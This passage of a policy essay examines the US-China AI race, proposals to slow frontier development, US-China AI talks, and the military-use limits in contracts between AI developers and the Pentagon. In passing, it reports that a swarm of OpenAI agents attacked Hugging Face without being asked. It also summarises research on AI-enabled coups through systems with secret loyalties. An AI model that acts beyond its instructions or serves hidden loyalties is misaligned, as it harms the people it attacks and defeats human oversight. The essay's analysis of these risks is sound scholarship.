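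Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, makes a related point about regulation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that governments give up safety rules in the hope of a lasting lead, but leads in AI last only months, and the lack of rules exposes every country to misuse and accidents. This doesn't count directly against Anthropic, which has lobbied for regulation, but it describes the politics around the company rather well. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts that when Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Donald Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump had accepted that America must lead but rejected the caution that was supposed to come with that lead.

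Anthropic replies that a comfortable lead would make the race safer. When rivals are level, it argues, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments become reluctant to regulate. The argument is good but incomplete, because American companies also race one another, and a two-year lead over China would not change that. Amodei accepts this and wants a common legal framework for companies in democracies.

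Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic's safety practices spread to competitors, who want to attract the same recruits. But he argues that Anthropic also encourages those competitors to race by competing at the frontier.

### What China is trying to do

Much of the argument depends on China's intentions, and the developers are themselves the source of most of their claims about those intentions. Anthropic says that the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips and that its military has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation by last year. If these claims are right, China is certainly competing and intends to use AI in war.

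China's official AI plans don't establish that its government is racing to build superintelligence. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, a national ambition but not a plan to build one decisive machine. Anthropic itself describes the government's more recent "AI+" initiative as an effort to get AI into the economy and the state, with an emphasis on "embodied intelligence" such as robots. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said his goal is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of going beyond that to superintelligence.

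Those who think democracies must lead can answer that a government's intentions can change faster than its AI capabilities. If Chinese companies come close to powerful AI, the CCP can take control of it, whatever the party planned in 2017. That is a fair reason not to rely on Beijing's restraint. But intentions still affect whether an agreement is possible. A country that mainly wants robots and productive factories has more reason to accept limits on superintelligence than one whose whole strategy depends on it.

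Beijing describes itself as a partner in governing AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes its foreign ministry as saying in May 2026 that the US and China should work together so that AI "better serves the progress of human civilization". Beijing was less receptive to Amodei's proposals in September. Alberto reports that the Chinese side called them a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a state newspaper, accused him of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The complaint has some basis, since Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to chips while asking for its cooperation, but it is also self-serving, because Beijing would gain if those restrictions were lifted. Its talk of serving humanity also doesn't address the evidence from Xinjiang.

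### What six months would cost

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the size of a lead. Suppose a developer stops improving its models for six months to work only on safety. A 12-month lead means that its rival, at the rival's current pace, would need 12 months to match what the developer has now. During the pause, a rival that keeps to this pace makes six months of progress, and one that responds by working 50% faster makes nine.

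| Lead at the start | After the pause, passive rival | After the pause, rival that speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months behind | 5 months behind |
| 12 months | 6 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| 24 months | 18 months ahead | 15 months ahead |

If the developer starts with a four-month lead, the rival overtakes it during the pause in both cases. With a 24-month lead, the developer remains well ahead. With a 12-month lead, it is still ahead after the pause but may not be for long. If the rival keeps up its faster pace after the developer resumes at its old one, the developer loses half a month of its lead every month. Its remaining three-month lead would be gone in six months, while the 15 months left from a 24-month lead would last two and a half years.

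The example leaves out copying. A rival that learns from the leader's models would run out of new ones to learn from as it caught up, so the four-month row is probably too pessimistic for the leader. The example also includes only one competitor. In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called this "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the preceding weeks. If only one company pauses, its American competitors will probably pass it long before a Chinese one does.

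### A lead and a slowdown at once

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI was untenable because authoritarian states would continue. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow down, and he gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

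He proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way.
- Democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

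He also insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and asked for tighter chip controls and better protection against copying, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

His January essay had already combined the two aims on a smaller scale. Export controls would create the buffer, and democracies would use it to build more carefully. The aims are consistent, but the size of the lead is a problem. If American companies took a year longer to reach critical capabilities and China kept its pace, an American lead of six to seven months would become a Chinese lead of five to six months. Even the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would be barely enough, since a two-year delay would use all of it.

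A delay would shrink the American lead less if China slowed down too. If chip controls held China to half its current pace, a one-year American delay would shrink the lead by six months, which is about the size of the present lead. ChinaTalk also argues that Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. If American companies held back finished models for an extra six months, their Chinese competitors would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or widen. But delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside American laboratories. Limiting their compute or their use of AI in research would, and ChinaTalk expects that to give up part of the lead, though probably not all of it. Delaying releases therefore protects the lead best but does the least to achieve what Amodei wants the time for.

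His proposals for legislation in November raise the same problem. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic now keeps a newly trained frontier model out of most research on future models for 14 days, and that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a 90-day wait stopped all progress, which it wouldn't, a six-month lead over a passive rival would last through one wait but be gone after two. Under a rule that applies to every generation of models, the leader would have to keep renewing its lead or get its rival to agree to wait as well.

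Critics attack the plan from both sides. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) states one objection in its title. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that safe superintelligence needs many years of slowdown and that the American lead is far too short to allow this. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a deal with China. Only if that failed, and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, would he resume, as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland's plan has the advantage of allowing the time he thinks is needed, but it depends much more heavily on an agreement that neither government has shown much sign of wanting.

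A model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute helps show what such an agreement would need. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a race between two players that depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's prize, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these values, both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. Amodei fears the last of these. On the newspaper's account, the follower stops sprinting when it believes that catastrophe would do great harm, not when it runs short of chips. The model can't establish what Xi Jinping believes, but it suggests that persuading Beijing of the danger deserves at least as much effort as restricting its chips. The newspaper counts three paragraphs on chips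 in Amodei's essay and only one sentence on sharing information about incidents.

Verification may be harder still. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improving AI with SALT, the US-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering everyday questions. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes that Amodei is aware of the risk of secret non-compliance. Until compliance can be verified, a government that slows down under an agreement will still want a lead in case others cheat.

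### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments did begin to talk about AI. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. They formalised it after Xi's visit to Washington in September, and the White House said that it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The dialogue is called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

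An incident channel is a modest but sensible measure. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations would allow. He said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. That gives some support to Anthropic's view that talks go best from a position of strength, but it is not evidence that China would negotiate more willingly if it were further behind.

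On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints Bessent's account alongside one from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's account, Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI "under human control".

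Washington had tightened its technology restrictions days before the meeting, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, and the meeting produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said that the United States opposed and would not allow any "globalist" regulation that might restrain AI, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported. The commitments that the two governments described in public cover warnings, testing and human control, but do not limit how fast either country develops AI, so for now any slowdown in the United States would reduce its lead.

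## Which uses do developers refuse even to democratic governments?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei lists democracies second among those who might use AI to seize or abuse power. The CCP is first, non-democratic countries with large data centres are third, and AI companies, including his own, are fourth. He thinks that laws and customs normally stop a democratic government from turning its army and spies on its own people, but that a government could use AI to get around them because AI takes so few people to operate. He therefore proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

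The rule is far too broad if read literally, since democracies and autocracies both have tanks and spies. It has to refer to the features that make a government autocratic, but Amodei never defines them. He does apply the rule to four uses of AI, which gives some idea of what it covers.

He calls two of them, mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda, "entirely illegitimate". Surveillance can let a government identify everyone who disagrees with it and punish them before they organise, while propaganda that controls what people think makes punishment unnecessary. He finds it harder to draw a line for fully autonomous weapons and for strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck", an AI that helps a leader plan diplomacy, war and economic policy, because a democracy may need both to defend itself. He asks for extreme care and safeguards in these two cases rather than a ban.

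Strategic advice may be the hardest of the four to limit, because a model that can work out how to split an enemy coalition can also work out how to split a parliamentary opposition if asked. No developer has published a specific limit on strategic advice for military customers.

The published and reported limits also contain no explicit ban on propaganda itself, one of the two uses that Amodei considers wholly illegitimate. A month after the essay, he named only mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons as uses that Anthropic would refuse the Pentagon. Anthropic's older ban on disinformation may still cover propaganda, but neither OpenAI's list of prohibited uses nor the reported terms of Google's contract mentions it.

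### A refusal that could expire

In his February statement, Amodei refuses mass domestic surveillance on principle. He says that where it is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life. Anthropic's limit on surveillance is therefore deliberately stricter than the law.

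Amodei refuses fully autonomous weapons mainly on the ground that today's models are not reliable enough. He says such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that the Department did not accept Anthropic's offer to help make them more reliable. A more reliable model could remove this objection even if nobody's views on democracy changed. Amodei gives no error rate or test for deciding when a model is reliable enough. He also says these weapons need oversight and safeguards that don't yet exist, so reliability alone might not satisfy him.

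In the January essay, Amodei worried more about too few "fingers on the button" than about reliability. He feared that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Better technology makes this danger worse, because accurate drones that obey one person would be more useful in a coup than drones that often hit the wrong target. Amodei suggested that branches of government other than the executive might have to help oversee drone armies. If concentrated control is his deeper concern, the refusal should continue after the reliability problem is solved, and Anthropic would do well to say so before the models improve.

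Amodei seems to have held the same position in private. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) describes his emails with Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, made public in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Amodei kept to the same two limits throughout, while the Department asked for "all lawful uses". The Department later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two were still in court in late October, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

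### What OpenAI's contract adds to the law

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work the day after Amodei's statement. It announced three red lines in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Department would not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI claimed the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

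OpenAI also published some of the contract's wording, which Anthropic has not done. The wording allows the Department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" but adds restrictions. OpenAI negotiated further wording on surveillance, which it published on 2 March.

| Subject | Restriction | Origin of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control by the model where law or policy requires human control | Existing law and Department policy |
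| Other high-stakes decisions | No decisions by the model where the same rules require human approval | Existing law and Department policy |
| Testing | Rigorous tests before use in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems | Department directive of January 2023 |
| Private information | Compliance with the Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes and intelligence rules | Existing law, a presidential order and Department policy |
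| Monitoring of "U.S. persons" | No "unconstrained" monitoring of their private information | Mostly existing law, to which the clause refers |
| Policing | No domestic law enforcement except as the law permits | Existing law |
| Purchased data (2 March) | No deliberate tracking of U.S. persons, even with data bought commercially | The contract itself |
| Intelligence agencies (2 March) | No use by the NSA and similar Department agencies without a new agreement | The Department's assurance to OpenAI |
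| Deployment | Cloud only, with OpenAI's safety filters and cleared staff | OpenAI's own conditions |

The original wording of OpenAI's contract added almost nothing to what the law and the Department's own rules already required. OpenAI's red line rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract prohibits this only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Department can rewrite it.

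Repeating the law in a contract still has some value, because an illegal use then also breaches the contract, and OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement in response. The company also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Department could not loosen the limits by changing its rules. That would be a real gain, but the published wording only partly supports this claim. The wording gives a date for the directive in the testing requirement, but none for the policies that determine when a weapon needs human control. The Department could therefore argue that the contract refers to whatever policies are in force at the time.

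OpenAI also relies heavily on technical limits. It argues that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because that would require running the model on the weapon itself. Cloud-only access rules out some designs, but a drone with a working data link can be controlled from a distant server. OpenAI's filters and staff would have to catch any uses that the cloud limit doesn't prevent.

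It is unclear how much the developers can see. In February, OpenAI said that its setup would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines. In July, it acknowledged that its visibility in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited". In August, OpenAI said in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) that it neither had nor should have an oversight role over the government, and it promised public oversight bodies $5 million in training, support and credits for its products. These statements don't strictly contradict one another, because a supplier can check that a customer keeps to a contract without supervising a government. But they suggest that nobody should count on OpenAI to discover a breach.

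Outsiders know even less. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They cover the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and include one contract for OpenAI's classified work. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. Automated decision-making is close to OpenAI's third red line, though many automated decisions are not high-stakes.

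### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

On 8 July OpenAI published a fuller set of principles, which it says also apply to its existing work for the Department. The accompanying post, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), repeated the three red lines and called them "contractual restrictions". That description is misleading for weapons, because the contract wording OpenAI had already published was conditional.

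In its principles, OpenAI says it does not support systems that select and engage targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". But it adds that a human need not approve every action. People can instead decide in advance what type of target a system may attack, in what area and for how long. Under this rule, an officer could send out drones, which many people would call autonomous weapons, to destroy any tank they find in a valley during the next two hours.

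There is a decent argument for allowing this, because a missile defence system may have to fire faster than anyone can press a button, and an officer who sets narrow limits has made a real decision. But it differs from the promise the public hears. As late as 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that OpenAI's July principles bar the military from using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Anthropic's proposed terms sound stricter. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026), they require a person to remain in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike. Even this requirement leaves open whether the person must approve the strike itself.

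Some of the principles go further than the contract. OpenAI won't support using its models to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, to fabricate evidence or to circumvent elections. It also says that human judgment must be "meaningful in practice", because reviewers may defer to a machine or lack the time to check it. These are company rules, so OpenAI can change them. It expects its decisions on particular projects to build up into something like case law. Courts normally publish their precedents, so other people can find out what the law is, but OpenAI promises to share its precedents with its staff and makes no such promise to the public.

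### Google and xAI

Google reached a classified deal with the Pentagon in April 2026. Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the deal covers "any lawful government purpose", citing one person familiar with the matter. The Jerusalem Post quotes more of the reported wording, which Reuters could not verify. Under that wording, Google and the Pentagon agree that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that it "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control".

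This is a weak restriction. "Should not" reads more like an expectation than a prohibition. The words about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case Google would accept mass surveillance of Americans if it were properly supervised. The contract reportedly gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its filters.

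A Google spokesperson described the limits as a "consensus" between the private and public sectors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. But more than 600 Google employees had urged Sundar Pichai not to allow classified work at all.

xAI appears to have asked for no limits of its own. A defence official confirmed its classified agreement to Axios, and Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that the company accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard. xAI has not published the wording. On the public evidence, the only restrictions on how the Department uses Grok are those the law already imposes.

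### Profiling a city

An example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose an agency in the Department buys a year of phone-location and browsing records for everyone in an Ohio city. It asks a model to profile each resident, including where they worship, whom they meet and which protests they have attended. The agency's lawyers have concluded this is legal. The agency then makes the same request about a city abroad.

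| Terms | The city in Ohio | The city abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exceptions | No | Yes, if it is lawful foreign intelligence |
| OpenAI's contract, original wording | Probably, if the agency sets some constraints | Yes, for a defined foreign intelligence purpose |
| OpenAI's contract after 2 March | No for U.S. persons, unclear for others | Yes, but not for the NSA without a new agreement |
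| OpenAI's July principles | No, unless the programme counts as authorised and constrained | The surveillance ban does not apply |
| Google's contract, as reported | It "should not", but Google has no veto | Yes, if lawful |
| xAI's contract, as reported | Yes, if lawful | Yes, if lawful |

OpenAI's original wording banned only "unconstrained" monitoring. An agency that limited who could read the profiles, or deleted them after five years, could claim to have constrained it. Wording added on 2 March closes that gap by naming commercially acquired data. It is the clearest case of OpenAI winning a restriction stricter than the law, and it covers the practice Amodei had described four days earlier. The clause still forbids only "deliberate" tracking of Americans, so an agency that collects their records while looking for somebody else might not break it.

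The contract protects U.S. persons, a term that in American surveillance law covers citizens and permanent residents but not foreign students, tourists or people in the country illegally. OpenAI's July principles protect more people, because they define domestic surveillance as surveillance of a government's own population "or other people within its jurisdiction". But they prohibit less than the contract does. They forbid only "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, and they forbid inferring sensitive traits only if the government then uses them to disadvantage people.

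Anthropic's refusal, which looks the simplest, depends on the word "mass", and Amodei does not define it. The word surely covers profiling a whole city, but it might not cover profiling the 400 people who attended one protest, even though that could do more damage to democracy.

All of these contracts are also with the Department. A civilian agency that wanted the same profiles would buy its AI under other terms or get it through a contractor. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* raises this problem with Palantir, which supplies Claude to classified customers and also provides immigration authorities with software for tracking down migrants. The article doesn't show that those authorities used Claude to track migrants, and it says the arrangement doesn't fundamentally contradict Amodei's red lines. But it argues that a company could respect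 those lines and still help strengthen autocracy at home.

### Why only domestic surveillance?

Every company that refuses to help profile people in Ohio would let at least some customers profile people in the foreign city. The Decoder points out the same asymmetry in Amodei's essay, where he rules out surveillance and propaganda at home but wants democracies to use AI to "win the information war" against autocracies.

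If mass surveillance is wrong because it takes away people's freedom, it is hard to see why their nationality should matter. Amodei says that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity, and the law on such crimes protects people regardless of nationality. A company that takes this view needs a reason to help a democracy conduct mass surveillance of a foreign city if it would refuse to help with the same surveillance at home.

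The usual reason for treating domestic and foreign surveillance differently comes from the law of foreign intelligence. States have always spied on one another, and a democracy that couldn't would be easy to surprise. American law reflects this distinction. In 1990 the Supreme Court decided that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. OpenAI makes the same argument briefly in its principles. It says that states generally recognise a need to collect foreign intelligence "under appropriate limits", but that mass domestic surveillance damages the relationship between a government and the people under its jurisdiction, on which democratic accountability depends.

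There is a good argument for treating the domestic and foreign cases differently. The American government can arrest, tax and deport people in Ohio, but it can do much less to someone in Lyon. Many people in Ohio also vote on whether the government stays in office. If people at home are afraid to organise, nobody can hold it to account, including for what it does abroad.

But the argument is weaker when the foreigners are within reach of that government's weapons. People in a city that a foreign army is bombing or occupying are under its power but have no vote, so being profiled may matter more to them than to the government's own citizens. The need for foreign intelligence doesn't justify collecting everything either, because an agency can watch a foreign army, a weapons programme or a suspected terrorist without profiling every resident of a city. The companies distinguish mass surveillance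 from other surveillance at home, and they could do the same abroad.

Not all democracies accept the distinction either. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the constitutional privacy rights of foreigners abroad, though it did not forbid surveillance of them. A rule that protects only citizens can also fail to protect them, because two allies could each watch the other's people and exchange the results without either carrying out domestic surveillance.

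Developers that protect only a country's own residents can therefore consistently claim to defend democratic self-government. The broader claim that they defend human freedom would also require them to limit what democracies may do to people elsewhere.

### Surveillance and power grabs in democracies

Amodei's rule assumes that a democracy can come to resemble its adversaries in some respects while remaining a democracy. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied how this might happen. They compared six AI systems already in use or recently tried:

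- Flock Safety's network of number-plate cameras in the United States
- police vans with live facial recognition in Britain
- SlimmeCheck, a system for detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam
- Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang
- Sfera, a facial recognition system in the Moscow metro

The researchers gathered public evidence on ten stages of each system's life, from the original idea through purchase and testing to oversight and current use. They then looked for features that helped to produce any of six authoritarian practices, such as weakening accountability or punishing people before they act. They had expected these features to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear divide. Police in Moscow used a fare-payment system to detain 141 people for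 protesting. American officers had to record why they searched Flock's number-plate data, but often entered reasons too vague to audit.

The Lavender case bears most directly on the companies' promises of human oversight. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that the target was a man, although the system wrongly identified about one person in ten. The Israeli army says its analysts verify that targets meet the legal criteria. If the reports are right, human review made almost no difference. A contract that requires "appropriate" human oversight would need to specify how long a review takes, what the reviewer sees and how often reviewers reject the machine's answer.

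The study does not show that democracies and autocracies use AI in equally harmful ways. The researchers chose systems of surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving those that restrain them for later work. They were therefore likely to find something worrying everywhere. Six cases, studied mostly through public sources in English, cannot establish how common the problems are. The outcomes also differed enormously. The system in Xinjiang helped the authorities send Uyghurs to detention camps, whereas Amsterdam scrapped SlimmeCheck, the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled, after audits found that it was biased.

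None of these systems needed a frontier model, and the one in Xinjiang reportedly used simple rules to decide whom to detain. So a refusal by Anthropic or OpenAI would not have prevented any of them. A frontier model could, however, read the material and make sense of it, which still takes a lot of people.

Other researchers worry about a sudden seizure of power. Like Amodei, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) from the idea that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a would-be dictator needs. They describe three dangers. A leader could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the state. Or a small group could gain exclusive access to capabilities that help with a coup, such as cyberattack or strategic planning. They recommend rules against such uses, audits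 for hidden loyalties and wider access to the most powerful systems.

The paper analyses what could happen and is not evidence that anyone has attempted such a coup. But it shows what the companies' red lines leave out. A ban on fully autonomous weapons addresses part of the first danger, but a ban on surveillance does little about secret loyalties, which a developer's own employees might be best placed to insert. An "any lawful use" standard does not protect against a coup if the person planning it also controls the officials who decide what is lawful.

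### The model that can refuse

One approach is to train models to refuse, which Anthropic has tried. In January 2026 it published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values and behaviour it wants its model Claude to have. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, quotes a passage saying that Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

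But the same document says it is for Anthropic's "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some specialised models "don't fully fit" it. Anthropic also told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes that the constitution does not govern the military's version of Claude. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because a military model that doesn't "fully fit" the constitution could still keep most of it, perhaps including this passage. Until Anthropic publishes which parts apply, outsiders cannot tell whether the military's version of Claude would refuse to help with a coup.

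An army can't easily rely on a model that may reject an order it has misunderstood, and a model on a classified network may have too little information to recognise an illegitimate seizure of power. But refusals matter more to a democracy's survival in the army than at any other customer, so a constitution that protects against coups everywhere except in the armed forces would omit that protection where it is most needed.

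Abiri argues that neither a company's constitution nor its contracts can replace public institutions, and that legislatures, treaties and the public should govern how armies use AI. OpenAI also says it supports legislation on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). In early December, House and Senate negotiators were close to releasing the final bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). If the final bill keeps Kelly's provision, human control over lethal force will no longer depend only on Department policy and a supplier's contract.

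## Who sets the limits, the company or the elected government?

Until Congress acts, the limits on military AI depend on what the Department of War and its suppliers agree to. The Department and Anthropic agreed for about two years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how that ended. The Department used Claude on terms that always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, though by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations. During those two years, it gave Anthropic the agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, top secret clearance. Its records from before March 2026 do not mention Anthropic as a possible supply chain risk.

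### From a negotiation to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and to let the Department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, required every Department contract for AI to include "any lawful use".

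The private talks stayed polite. Dario Amodei wrote to Emil Michael, the undersecretary handling them, that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models behave and were "not second-guessing" the Department's expertise. He offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Department had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Department.

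Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its contracts and from its contractors' work. Or he might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies fill defence orders ahead of other work.

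Amodei called these two threats "inherently contradictory", because one implies that Anthropic is a security risk and the other that Claude is essential to national security. They are less contradictory than he suggests, since an army can depend on a product while distrusting its maker, and has more reason to worry about the maker if it does. But an official who seriously feared that Anthropic would sabotage Claude would hardly force the company to keep supplying it.

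Donald Trump acted before the deadline, ordering every federal agency at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if that activity was unrelated to defence.

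OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department the same day. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei reportedly dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of the message and said it didn't reflect his considered views.

On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal determination, relying on a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that Anthropic had become an "unacceptable national security threat". The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here."

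### What the other suppliers accepted

Hegseth was right that other companies would take his terms. xAI and, reportedly, Google accepted lawful use as the only binding limit, and OpenAI accepted it with some restrictions, mostly drawn from existing law.

One of OpenAI's restrictions, however, conflicts with the Department's stated position. Hegseth had written on 27 February that the Department must have unrestricted access for every lawful purpose and that this position "has never wavered and will never waver". The wording that OpenAI published on 2 March rules out deliberately tracking Americans with commercially purchased data, which Amodei had described as legal. So when Hegseth signed the determination against Anthropic the next day, the Department had already accepted from OpenAI a limit stricter than the law, the kind of limit Anthropic had insisted on.

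His defenders could answer that OpenAI accepted the principle first and negotiated the details afterwards, while Anthropic rejected the principle. The two companies' attitudes do differ, but what the Department may do with their models differs much less.

Staff of OpenAI and Google, two of the companies that signed, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In a separate California case, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand the technology. Google's staff pushed the company out of Project Maven in 2018, but their appeal against classified work did not prevent its deal of April 2026. Because several competitors are now ready to supply the Pentagon, employees who persuade one company to withdraw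 are much less likely to keep a capability from the military.

### Two laws and two rulings

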